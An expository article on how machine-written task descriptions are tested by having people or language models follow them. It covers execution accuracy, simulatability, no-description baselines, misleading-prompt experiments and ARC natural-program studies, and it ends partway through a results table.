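# Human versus language-model executors when testing machine-generated task descriptions

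## What is tested when someone is asked to follow a machine-written task description?

A language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples. After *cat → cats*, *house → houses* and three more such pairs, it will usually turn the next noun into its plural. If researchers ask the model to describe the task, it may answer "Write the plural form of the given word". A task description like this, also called an induced instruction, is a statement of a task in ordinary language that a model writes from examples of the task or from behaviour it has learned.

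Engineers use such descriptions to prompt language models, in place of human-written prompts, and people read them to learn what a model has inferred from its examples. For either use, the usual test is to have an executor follow the description on new inputs and to count the correct outputs. The executor can be a person, a language model or a symbolic interpreter (a program that applies a formalised rule exactly as written), but in most published work it is a language model. A description that works for a model may not work for a person, and few studies have given the same machine-written description to both.

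### Instruction induction

Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2023) named the problem and introduced its first benchmark in *Instruction Induction*, which had circulated as a preprint since May 2022. Their prompt begins "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs", followed by a statement that the friend wrote an output for each input, the five input-output pairs, and the unfinished sentence "The instruction was". The model's completion of that sentence is the induced instruction. The researchers showed several candidate prompts to people and chose the one those people found clearest.

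The benchmark has 24 tasks. Some are mechanical, such as extracting the first letter of a word or adding two numbers. Others require knowledge of language or the world: putting a sentence into the passive, translating a word into German, picking the larger of two animals, or rating how similar two sentences are. All were designed to have short, simple instructions. The researchers split each task's examples into two sets. They drew 100 different samples of five examples from the "induce" set, and a model wrote one instruction from each sample. The "execute" set, normally 100 inputs, was hidden from that model and used for testing. Three tasks had fewer test inputs because their source data were small; the task of naming what several objects have in common had only 16.

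The held-out inputs matter because examples can fit more than one rule. Honovich and colleagues give a single pair as an example, with the input "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot". The rule could be to list the words that contain the letter T or the words that have three letters. Five pairs are usually enough to identify the rule. To check this, the researchers gave people the same examples and counted how many wrote a correct instruction. At least four out of five people succeeded in 23 of the 24 tasks, and two did in the remaining task, which involved choosing the larger animal.

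### Execution accuracy

One way to grade an induced instruction is to compare its wording with instructions that people wrote for the same task. Honovich and colleagues did this with BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. But similar wording is only a loose guide, since "Write an output for every input" gets some credit for having the form of an instruction, although it doesn't describe the task. Their second measure tests whether following the instruction produces the expected output. They define a correct instruction as one that "can guide humans to produce the expected output", but they approximate human behaviour by having a language model follow the instruction.

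For an instruction $I$, an executor $E$ and $N$ held-out inputs $x_n$ with expected outputs $y_n$, the execution accuracy is

$$A_E(I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{Score}\big(E(I, x_n),\, y_n\big)$$

Here $E(I, x_n)$ is the executor's output given the instruction and the input, without worked examples. $\mathrm{Score}$ is usually 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, with more lenient rules for tasks that allow several good answers. The original notation omits the executor because one predefined model fills that role throughout. Including $E$ makes clear that the score depends on both the instruction and the executor, so the same instruction may score differently with another executor.

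The result often reflects the executor's ability as well as the quality of the description. *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of written guidance for agents that operate a computer, tested every pairing of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B as writer and executor on 64 tasks. Each piece of guidance was fixed before execution. The guidance from GPT-5.5 was better under both executors, but its advantage was larger when GPT-5.5 was also the executor, at about 9.4 percentage points in success rate. With Qwen3.5-9B as executor, scores were substantially lower whichever model had written the guidance. A reader who saw only the success rates could easily attribute the executor's effect to the writing.

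In the 2023 paper, the executor was always InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Instructions written by a control group of people had an average execution accuracy of 66.4, compared with 43.6 for those written by InstructGPT itself and 6.5 for those written by the original GPT-3. The "human performance" in the abstract, of which InstructGPT achieves 65.7%, is therefore how well InstructGPT did when it followed instructions written by people. These models are now several generations old, and the figures are of interest mainly for the design behind them.

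People in that study helped choose the prompt and wrote the reference and control instructions. Nobody asked them to carry out a model-written instruction, so the paper contains no human execution score to compare with the 43.6. A full human replication would take more than 200,000 answers for each writing model, because each task has 100 instructions and most tasks have 100 test inputs.

Honovich and colleagues acknowledge that using InstructGPT, their best writer, as the only executor "might bias results towards its own generations". They kept it because preliminary experiments had turned up no other model that followed instructions as well. The concern is reasonable because a writer and an executor with the same training may share associations that other readers lack, so the executor may understand a phrase that others would find vague. They also list as a limitation that the metric requires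 a model that follows instructions well enough. To estimate a ceiling, they ran a set of verified, correct human instructions through the executor. On some tasks the control group's unverified instructions scored higher than this approximate ceiling, which the researchers attribute to variance in the executor. This suggests that a difference of a few points may have nothing to do with the wording.

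Later work used different writers, but the executors were still language models. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) introduced a method that generates many candidate instructions and keeps those with the best score. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks when a language model executed both. *GFlowPO* (2026) used the same 24 tasks, with Mistral-7B as writer and Gemma-7B as executor. Separating the two roles addresses the worry about self-preference, but a model still takes the place of a person as executor. The "human-level" claim in the 2022 title is about how well a model performs with the prompts.

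Whichever executor is used, a wrong rule can agree with the right one on a sample of held-out inputs. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, avoided this problem by using artificial rules over attributes with the levels low, medium and high. They made sure that the examples left only one rule possible, then asked four language models to state it. They checked whether the stated rule and the true one gave the same output for every possible input, or for up to 4,096 cases when there were too many inputs. The models often predicted new cases well from the examples but still failed to state the rule, typically because they included irrelevant attributes. A model's success at a task is therefore poor evidence that its description of the task is right. Outside such artificial settings, a complete comparison is rarely possible, so researchers rely on executors instead.

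### The correct answer and the model's answer

In the formula above, $y_n$ is the correct output for the task. A different quantity results if $y_n$ becomes the output that some particular model $M$ in fact produces, right or wrong:

$$S_H(D, M) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{Score}\big(H(D, x_n),\, M(x_n)\big)$$

Human simulatability is how well a person $H$ who has read a description $D$ can predict what the model will do on new inputs. Suppose a model that forms plurals writes "childs" for "child". A person who follows the description "Write the plural form of the word" answers "children", which is correct as an execution of the task but wrong as a prediction of the model. A person who follows "Add an s, whatever the word" answers "childs", which predicts the model correctly but is the wrong plural. The first description is therefore more useful as a prompt, while the second is better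 for anticipating the model's mistakes.

The word goes back to Lipton (2016), who used it in a stricter sense in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. There, a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The person works directly from the model, without an explanation. Lipton concluded that even linear models and decision trees fail this test once they are large enough, because human patience and memory are limited. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this sense, applying it to decision trees whose depth the researchers had restricted for the purpose.

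Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into an experiment they call forward simulation, which does not require the person to see inside the model. The person gets an explanation and an input, and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In a variant, counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the model's output and says what would have to change in the input for the output to change. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, adopted the general idea and defined a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Research on explanations in ordinary language now uses roughly this definition. For instance, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both people and language models made the predictions.

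The two targets are easy to confuse because they are the same whenever the model is right. If a model answers 90% of inputs correctly, a person who knows the task and ignores the description will predict the model's answer 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by choosing test items on which the model was right and wrong equally often, so that a person who always gave the true label would score only 50%. Even this precaution can fall short. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, balanced their items in a similar way and asked language models, instead of people, to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Some of these predictors were given only the general task and the class names, with no information about how the classifier behaved, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. That score requires matching at least 40% of the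 classifier's errors, which a predictor can do by attempting the task itself and making the same mistakes on hard cases.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish tests with real people from "functionally-grounded" tests, in which a formal proxy takes the place of people. They consider the latter most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy. Execution accuracy uses a language model as such a proxy. Honovich and colleagues compared possible executors with one another but report no comparison of InstructGPT's executions with those of people, so by this standard their proxy is plausible but unvalidated.

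### The baseline and the lift

Execution accuracy alone does not reveal how much the description contributed. A person who sees a film review and two buttons, "positive" and "negative", will probably guess the task without any instruction. The no-description baseline is the score that an executor reaches on the same inputs with no description, or with an empty one. Subtracting it gives the lift:

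$$L_E(I) = A_E(I) - A_E(\varnothing)$$

An executor's score without the description has to be subtracted from the same executor's score with it. Suppose people score 90% with a description and 85% without it, while a model scores 70% with it and 20% without it. The description added 5 points for people and 50 for the model, even though people scored higher with it. Comparing gains can also mislead, because an executor who starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points, so a small gain is weak evidence about the description's quality. Results should therefore include accuracy both with and without the description. The 43.6 and 66.4 of Honovich and colleagues are raw accuracies, although GPT-3's near-empty instructions, which mostly scored very low but did surprisingly well on one task, give some idea of where a baseline might lie.

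Lift can be negative. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), which compares ways of generating instructions, the INDUCT baseline raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B on a set of reasoning tasks from 85.04% to 89.28%, relative to a standard step-by-step prompt, but lowered that of Mistral Nemo 12B from 56.46% to 52.29%. Every prompt in the study, including the one without an induced instruction, contained a short phrase naming the task. The differences therefore measure what an instruction adds to that hint, which is less than it would add to a prompt with no hint.

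Studies differ in what they withhold from the baseline, so comparing their lifts depends on knowing exactly what was withheld. For the second target, researchers likewise subtract the score of a predictor who has seen no explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports its results this way, with a language model as the predictor. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics. The participants studied examples with the model's predictions, predicted new cases, went back to the same examples with explanations added, and predicted again. Before they saw any explanation, they were right 62.67% of the time on text and 70.74% on tables of personal data. LIME, a method that lists the features with the most weight in a prediction, added 11.25 points on the tables and 0.99 on text, where the margin of error was nearly ten points either way.

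Measuring a baseline is also harder with people. A model starts afresh with every prompt, so a researcher can run it with and without the description in any order. A person remembers the description after reading it, so the baseline must be measured first or with different people. In the first case, practice may account for part of the gain; in the second, the two groups may differ in ability.

### Four possible results

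When people and a model have each followed the same description, and each has a baseline, four results are possible, depending on whether each succeeds. Success means high accuracy and a clear improvement over the baseline, and the experimenter chooses the thresholds.

| | The model succeeds | The model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **People succeed** | The words probably convey the task | The words are probably sound, but the model misreads them or lacks the skill |
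| **People fail** | The model gets something from the words that people do not, or has a skill that they lack | The description is probably wrong or too vague, or the task is too hard for both |

If a human and a language model can both complete the task by following the description, that is the best evidence that the description works, but it doesn't show that the description is accurate. A capable human or model may notice what the writer must have meant and do that instead without saying so, whereas a symbolic interpreter doesn't correct errors in this way.

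When only the model succeeds, people may have failed because they lack a skill the task requires. This possibility should be considered before the more alarming one, that the text works on the model through associations ordinary readers do not have. For example, "Translate the word into German" is a perfect description of one of the 24 tasks, but a person who knows no German will fail with it. The lift does not reveal this problem, because it is close to zero for that person whether the description is good or bad. A further control can reveal it by having the same people follow a description known to be correct. If they fail with that one too, the problem is the match between people and task. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for something similar when they name human-produced explanations as an important baseline for tests with human users.

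The 2023 data contain a likely example of the reverse case, in which people would follow an instruction successfully and the model does not. For the task of giving a word's opposite, 60% of InstructGPT's instructions read "Reverse the input". As executor, InstructGPT took this literally and reversed the letters. Honovich and colleagues remark that the phrase could conceivably mean reversing the word's meaning. No people were tested, so it is unknown whether they would have read it that way, and many might well have reversed the letters too. The model may also fail because it lacks the skill a task requires. Even with five worked examples in its prompt, InstructGPT gave the second letter of a word correctly only 34% of the time, so a low score for "Extract the second letter of the input word" would not have been a reason to reject the instruction.

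If both the person and the model fail, the description is the most likely cause. For the task of putting sentences into the passive, 98% of InstructGPT's instructions said only to reverse the order of subject and object. Anyone who does this with "The authors supported the scientist" gets "The scientist supported the authors", which is still active and means something different. A competent person and a competent model would both make this mistake. In any such experiment, the wrong answers are worth recording and comparing. If they are identical, both followers most likely understood the description and were misled by it, whereas scattered wrong answers suggest that they could not tell what to do.

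## What happens when people and models are given the same instruction?

Honovich and colleagues used a language model's answers in place of people's and did not check whether the two agree. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave people and models the same instructions and compared what they did. Researchers wrote the instructions by hand, so the study does not directly test machine-written task descriptions. It is still relevant because many of the instructions were deliberately wrong, and an execution test should catch wrong descriptions.

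### The claim about models

The experiment checked an assumption in earlier work by two of the same researchers. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true. Each template puts different words around the two texts. They fall into four broad kinds, shown here with examples from the two studies.

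| Kind | Words that accompany the two texts | What a reader who obeys the words will do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that ...?" | Judge whether the hypothesis follows |
| Misleading | "Is the above paragraph a positive review?" | Carry out some other task |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | Guess, since the words ask for nothing |
| Null | None | Guess |

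Webson and Pavlick reasoned that anyone who understands instructions should do better with instructive words than with the other kinds, but most of their models did not. When the models also had labelled examples, they learned just as fast with irrelevant words as with instructive ones. This was true even of GPT-3, the largest model in the study. Results with misleading words varied from model to model. Only the null templates were clearly worse for every model.

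Without any examples, most of the models scored barely above chance. The exception was T0, which its makers had fine-tuned on dozens of datasets phrased as instructions. T0++, the version with the most training data, scored differently on the different kinds of template. But it scored 78% on the inference task both with a proper instruction and with an instruction to judge whether the sentence was grammatical. Every sentence in the dataset is grammatical, so a model that followed the grammar instruction would have answered "yes" each time and scored 52.7%.

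Webson and Pavlick concluded that models probably do not use instructions as people do, but they had not tested people and were assuming how people would respond. One of their irrelevant templates was a remark that inflections are annoying and that Middle English thankfully lost most of them. A model scored 72% with it, and they found it difficult to imagine a person doing the same.

### The experiment with people

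Webson and colleagues kept 22 of the earlier prompts and edited them lightly, for instance by adding a line break so that people could tell the premise from what followed. They used each of the ten misleading prompts with five pairs of texts and each of the other twelve with twelve pairs, for 194 items in total. They picked the pairs by hand and kept them as easy and unambiguous as they could, to measure the effect of the instruction rather than people's skill at inference.

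The researchers also chose every misleading item so that the task stated in the instruction (the surface task) and the inference task have opposite answers. If both answers were "yes", a "yes" would not show which task the person had done. In one item, the premise is that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the next sentence is "A female rabbit is called a buck". The instruction is to say whether the premise and the next sentence have lots of similar words. Someone who compares the words answers "yes", and someone who judges whether the sentence follows from the premise answers "no".

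Over three days, the researchers collected 597 responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person answered one test item without feedback, then four control items. Two of the controls checked whether they could do a surface task, and two checked whether they could do inference. The researchers excluded 93 people who finished all five items in less than about 33 seconds, which left 504. They did not exclude anyone for failing the controls.

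T0++, Flan-T5 (another model fine-tuned on instructions), GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 received the same items. All scores, for people and models, measure agreement with the inference task, even where the instruction was to do something else.

### Irrelevant words

People did about as well with irrelevant instructions as with instructive ones. On the prompt about inflections, they scored 0.79, while T0++ and Flan-T5 scored 0.83, GPT-4 0.75 and GPT-3.5 0.67. Each model score comes from only twelve items, so the best and worst models are two items apart, and the human score comes from about 30 people if the sample was evenly spread. These results are enough to show that people could still do the task, but not to rank people and models. The 0.79 is also not strictly comparable with the 72% that had seemed implausible for a person, because the later study used easier items.

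The layout may explain much of this. In irrelevant items, the hypothesis still appeared in quotation marks, followed by a question mark, above "Yes" and "No" buttons. A person who sees this will probably ask whether the sentence is true according to the passage. The null items had the same buttons but no quotation marks or question mark, and people did worse on them.

This complicates the no-description baseline, because a sentence about zoning law would show a positive lift over an empty prompt on the inference task, even though it contains no information about that task. To measure what a description's meaning adds, an experimenter also needs a baseline that replaces the description with irrelevant text of similar length and layout. On these easy inference items, an instructive sentence would show almost no lift over that baseline, for people or for models.

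### Misleading words

When given misleading instructions, people mostly followed them literally and so scored low on inference. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to carry on with the inference task whatever the instruction was, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but its behaviour varied greatly between prompts. When asked whether the passage had the same meaning as the second sentence, for example, people scored 0 on inference, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6, and T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1, which means GPT-4 ignored the instruction on all five items.

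The control items help rule out the possibility that people were just bad at inference. Among the 384 participants who got both inference controls right, the results were much the same. Among the 238 who got both surface-task controls right, inference scores under misleading instructions were far lower still, so these people had followed the instructions even more strictly. The remaining participants, more than half of the 504, either misjudged at least one surface task or did something other than what it asked. The human average therefore combines strict readers with looser ones and should not be treated as a single standard for what people do.

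A small pilot with undergraduates shows how much people differ when they have time to think. Each student answered 32 items under the same instruction throughout. Some were told after each answer whether it was correct for the inference task, which was to judge whether a sentence followed from a passage. One of these students, told to judge whether the sentence paraphrased the passage, soon worked out the real task. Two others were told to judge grammar. One eventually recognised the inference task, while the other never settled on an interpretation. A student who had the grammar instruction but no feedback noticed that nearly every sentence was grammatical and began to wonder whether "grammar" was meant to include being true to the text. With eight students in the feedback group, the pilot can only show that such responses are possible.

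Models also tend to carry on with the familiar task outside inference tasks. Webson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Joel Jang and colleagues, who gave models negated instructions on nine question-answering and sentence-completion datasets. InstructGPT and OPT performed well below 13-year-olds.

### Scoring a wrong description

Suppose a task description is wrong, and an executor obeys it on a share $c$ of the inputs and does the familiar task on the rest. Let $q$ be the score that perfect obedience would earn on the intended task, and $d$ the executor's score when it ignores the description. Its execution accuracy is then roughly

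$$A = c\,q + (1-c)\,d$$

For T0++, the formula gives $c = 0$. Obeying the grammar question would have given a score of $q = 0.527$, but the model scored 0.78, the same as its score with a proper instruction ($d = 0.78$). The formula is a simplification, since an executor may also mix the two tasks on one input, as some of the students did.

A wrong description scores well when the executor has a low $c$. A person who follows the same description faithfully will fail, so the text will appear to work for the model and not for people. The model succeeded without using the description, but a researcher could mistake this result for evidence that the text carries meaning only the model can detect. The lift distinguishes the two explanations, because a model that ignores the description scores about the same without it.

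The value of $q$ depends on the test inputs. Webson and colleagues set $q$ to zero by choosing items with opposite answers, so any points on the inference task had to come from disobedience or error. If a wrong rule and the right one agree on 90% of ordinary test inputs, even a perfectly obedient executor scores 0.90 with the wrong description, and the test can hardly detect the mistake. Experimenters who suspect a particular mistake in a description should therefore include inputs on which the mistaken and intended rules give different outputs.

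### Newer models

The models in these two studies are several generations old. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), Farajidizaji and Raina ran a similar test on five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models. Each model saw the same inputs with an ordinary instruction and with a contrary one, which told it to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. A model failed if it gave the same answer under both instructions. The researchers counted failures only on inputs the model got right under the ordinary instruction, which excludes cases where it did not know the answer. The table gives the failure rates in per cent, averaged over three wordings of each instruction, for four of the five sizes (in billions of parameters) and five of the nine datasets.

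| Dataset | 0.8B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.7 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.8 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.6 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.7 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.7 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The smallest model nearly always ignored the contrary instruction on reading and sentiment tasks, and the largest nearly always followed it. On MultiArith, however, the 27B model failed more often than the 9B model. In the middle of the size range, whether models followed the instruction depended heavily on its wording. The 9B model's 57.3% on financial news is the mean of three wordings with a standard deviation of 47 points, so rewording the instruction could determine whether the model mostly followed it. This matters for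 research on induced instructions, which often uses executors of about this size, such as the 7B model in *GFlowPO*.

Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. That may have made the models less obedient. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, contains 1,012 instructions that go against habits models acquire in training, such as writing code without comments or giving a deliberately wrong answer. In its English half, Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 with thinking and 40.3 without. The best model, OpenAI's o3 at its high setting, scored 75.7. On the deliberately wrong answers alone, scores ranged from 93.9 for o3-mini to 0 for DeepSeek-V3.1, although the two models were released within a year of each other. Language models graded the answers and, after some tuning, agreed with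 expert-verified scores in 98% of cases. Developers have since replaced most of the tested models with newer ones.

Two benchmarks test models on rules that contradict their learned expectations, which is closer to the problem of a wrong description. *Absurd World* (2026) uses small, fully specified tasks and reports failures that arise specifically when the stated rule conflicts with those expectations. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) redefines logical operators in the prompt and reports that models often commit to one interpretation without justification.

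A large recent model will usually obey a plain instruction to depart from the usual task, and a small one often won't. How either would treat a wrong task description is less certain. The contrary instructions in the Qwen study are explicit, with phrases such as "intentionally select an incorrect option", whereas a wrong description looks like any other instruction. This could make a model less likely to follow it. But a wrong description also doesn't ask the model to say something false, which training may have made it reluctant to do, and this could make the model more likely to follow it. The Qwen results do not show which effect is stronger. The study also had no human participants. People who have to give the opposite sentiment for hundreds of reviews will sometimes slip, and without their error rate it is hard to say whether a failure rate of 3% is better or worse than human.

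### Rules for a matched comparison

To test a task description, people and models must both get exactly the same wording, including the answer options. Webson and Pavlick found that ALBERT, a small model, was 22 points more accurate when "yes" and "no" had their natural roles than when they were reversed. This effect was larger than any they found from changing the kind of template. Even in the 2023 experiment, the instructions didn't match exactly. The GPT models got an extra message telling them to answer only "Yes" or "No", while people read an introduction that promised ten cents for each correct answer. That promise could encourage people to guess what the researchers wanted.

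Identical wording can be unfair when the question is instead who does a job better. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, replaced people with language models in crowdsourcing pipelines, where different workers do the many small steps of a large job. The replications were a course assignment, according to *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025). Models could reproduce some of the workers' abilities, but success varied, partly with how well the person giving the instructions understood what models can do. Wu and colleagues also discuss how people and models differ in their sensitivity to instructions. Wording that suits a crowd worker may therefore make a model look less capable than it is, and vice versa. Each side should have instructions adapted to it when the aim is to compare workers, but not when the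 aim is to test a description, because adapting the text would change what is being tested.

People and models also both need competence controls, which should come after the test item because people who practise the inference task first are more likely to see inference in whatever comes next. It is safer to use these controls to interpret results than to exclude participants. Excluding everyone who failed to follow a control instruction would leave a sample of instruction followers, which would bias the study towards finding that people follow instructions. Webson and colleagues avoided this by reporting the restricted groups separately from the main result.

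Attention checks raise a milder form of the same problem, but some screening is unavoidable. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024), people and a model got the same instructions for writing relationship advice. The researchers removed 91 people who could not recall their instructions, about one in five, and kept 360. Speed is a cruder criterion, but it does not depend on which task the person chose to do. When Webson and colleagues put the fast responders back in, all scores moved towards 0.50, as expected from people who click at random, and the main pattern remained.

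Models should face the same checks as people. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compared how people and four language models judge whether someone has broken a rule, such as a ban on vehicles in a park. The researchers gave both groups an attention check, which three of the 120 human participants failed. After the researchers removed model answers that failed the check or were off the scale, 2,784 responses remained for GPT-4o and 3,840 for each of the other models. If they had screened only the people, they would have kept more than a thousand unusable model answers. They also wrote new scenarios to use alongside the published ones, which could have been in the models' training data.

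The number of items each person answers also matters. The students in the pilot reinterpreted their instructions as they worked through the items, which a model cannot do when it gets each input in a fresh prompt. Giving each person only one item prevents this, but a few hundred answers then require as many participants. If that is too expensive, the experimenter can at least withhold feedback and analyse each person's first answer separately.

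Giving people and models exactly the same exposure to a task may be unfair to models. Webson and colleagues cite Andrew Lampinen's (2022) argument that a language model has learned to continue text of every sort. A bare question with no examples may not indicate what sort of continuation the tester wants, and a blank line or a joke about the question would be a reasonable continuation. Participants in most psychological experiments get an introduction and some practice first. Webson and colleagues addressed this by using instruction-tuned models and giving people no practice, which they admit is contrived for people. They agree with Lampinen that future studies would probably learn more about a model's competence by including a few examples.

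That remedy is a problem for task descriptions because worked examples can give the task away, as they did for the student who recovered the inference task from feedback alone. It is then unclear whether the executor learned from the description or the examples. Practice items from an unrelated task would avoid this by showing both people and models that the answer should be short and what form it should take, without revealing the rule.

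Two further precautions apply only to the human participants. The first is to make sure that they answer the questions themselves. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used a classifier to look for machine-written text in Mechanical Turk workers' summaries of medical abstracts, and concluded that machines already produced much of the text that researchers collect through crowdsourcing. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* also found that crowd workers often use language models, and that this can make their output more uniform. If a participant pastes the task description into a chatbot, the test compares one model with another, and people and models will appear to agree. Participants are less tempted to use a chatbot for yes-or-no answers than for summaries, but those answers contain no prose to check for machine writing. Researchers could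 check the online sample by comparing it with participants tested in a supervised room.

The other precaution is to decide in advance what counts as the human score. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) notes that critics faulted earlier comparisons of GPT-4 and crowd workers for focusing on individual workers rather than the whole annotation process. Its own comparison collected 40 labels for each of 3,177 pieces of text, 127,080 in total, and combined them with eight algorithms. Pooling makes sense for getting accurate labels but is less useful for judging a description, because a majority vote can hide that a third of readers misunderstood it.

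### A worked example

In an invented example, a model scores 0.90 on a task with a description and 0.80 without it. People score 0.60 with the same description and 0.20 without it.

| Executor | With description | Without description | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| People | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

People have the lower score, but by lift they learned more from the text.

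The model had only 20 points left to gain, so it helps to compare errors as well. The description halved errors for both, from 20% of inputs to 10% for the model and from 80% to 40% for people. By that measure, it was equally useful to both. Neither measure supports the conclusion that the description did not help people.

The size of the sample decides how far to trust such differences. Suppose that each of the four scores comes from 100 independent answers. The standard error of the raw gap of 0.30 between model and people is

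$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{100} + \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} \approx 0.057$$

and the 95% interval is $0.30 \pm 1.96 \times 0.057$, or about 0.19 to 0.41. The difference between the two lifts is also 0.30, but it involves all four scores and so carries more uncertainty. Its standard error is about 0.081 and its interval about 0.14 to 0.46. The model's own lift of 0.10 has an interval that runs from just above zero to 0.20, so 100 answers per condition are barely enough to show that the description helped the model at all.

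These intervals assume that the answers are independent, which is true when 100 people answer one item each. If ten people answer ten items each, one person's misreading can make ten answers wrong. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 human answers carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval for the raw gap widens to roughly 0.13 to 0.47. Asking a model the same question 100 times creates a similar problem, because the repeated answers show how consistent the model is on that input but very little about how it would do on others.

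## Which descriptions can people follow and models not?

Webson and colleagues gave people and models short instructions that asked for a yes or a no. A description that guides someone through a procedure is a harder test. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021), Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues collected such descriptions for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then make the same change to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

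### One person describes, another builds

Two people split this work, a describer and a builder. The describer saw the example pairs and wrote instructions in three parts: what the builder would see in the new grid, how large the output should be, and what to do. The builder never saw the examples and had to produce the output from the instructions and the new grid, using tools for painting, copying and filling cells. The test used human executors, but people had also written all the descriptions.

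For 354 of the 400 tasks (88%), at least one description led another participant, the builder, to the correct grid. This share is higher than the success rate of a typical description because an algorithm steered the 323 participants towards finding one working description for each task. Builders succeeded in only about half of their attempts, and three independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. A builder with no description would rarely guess an exact grid, so the descriptions probably account for nearly all of the 50% success rate.

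Describers also had to solve the test grid from their own descriptions. The researchers discarded the descriptions of those who failed, so every description that reached a builder had worked for its writer. Some of the builders' failures were no doubt slips, but a writer's success with a description is weak evidence that other people can follow it.

### Machines with the same descriptions

Acquaviva and colleagues first tried a symbolic interpreter. They wrote a small programming language with 103 basic grid operations and trained a network to predict from a description which operations the program would need. A search then went through the most likely programs for twelve minutes per task and kept the best three. The system solved one of 183 test tasks from the words alone, 18 from the example pairs alone, and 22 with the best combination of both. The examples helped because the search could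 reject any program that failed on them, but it had no way to check programs against the words.

An interpreter makes no mistakes when it runs a program, so the failures came from translating the descriptions into code. Some descriptions may have had no equivalent in the programming language. The researchers kept adding operations to it but still could not guarantee that it covered every task.

The researchers later gave GPT-4 the 354 tasks that had a successful description. It solved 109, or 31%, but that includes tasks it solved using the examples, with or without the words. Its score from the words alone must have been lower, because it did best when it had both. The comparison favours people, since the researchers selected these tasks because a person had succeeded at each. The builders' average of about 50% is a fairer comparison with GPT-4's 31%, although it covers all 400 tasks and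 includes weaker descriptions. People were still ahead, but by much less than a comparison of 88% with one task in 183 would suggest.

To find out how people communicate these procedures, the researchers labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions. Direct commands were about as common as framing and validation phrases. Framing tells the builder what to look for in the grid before acting. Validation gives the builder a way to check the result, as in "You should end up with all blue boxes touching each other". Builders who have misread a command can use such a check to notice the mistake and try another reading. The program search was designed as if each sentence corresponded to a piece of code, so it misinterpreted framing and validation phrases.

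Describers also relied on what builders already knew. They could write that one shape should "bump into" another and expect the builder to stop the moving shape on contact, while a programmer has to choose an operation that moves a block until it touches something. GPT-4 failed on one description of this kind, which involved drilling a hole, when it had only the words, but solved the task when it also had the examples.

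### The same rule with two executors

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared two executors on task descriptions written by GPT-4. GPT-4 saw a task's examples and proposed five rules. A symbolic interpreter applied each rule to the examples, and GPT-4 revised the best rule after seeing the examples that rule had got wrong, for up to three rounds. The symbolic interpreter and GPT-4 then each applied the final rule to unseen inputs.

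They used four datasets. In ACRE, the rule states which objects switch on a light. In MiniSCAN, the rules translate made-up commands into sequences of colours. For example, if "siun" means BLUE and "mcneilt" means three times, "siun mcneilt" becomes BLUE BLUE BLUE. In List Functions, the rules turn one list of numbers into another. MiniARC is a version of ARC with five-by-five grids. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the executor got every unseen input right, followed by the percentage of individual outputs that were right.

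| Dataset | Tasks fully solved, symbolic interpreter | Tasks fully solved, GPT-4 | Outputs right, symbolic interpreter | Outputs right, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSCAN | 85.0 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 67.6 |
| List Functions | 61.2 | 50.0 | 71.2 | 65.8 |
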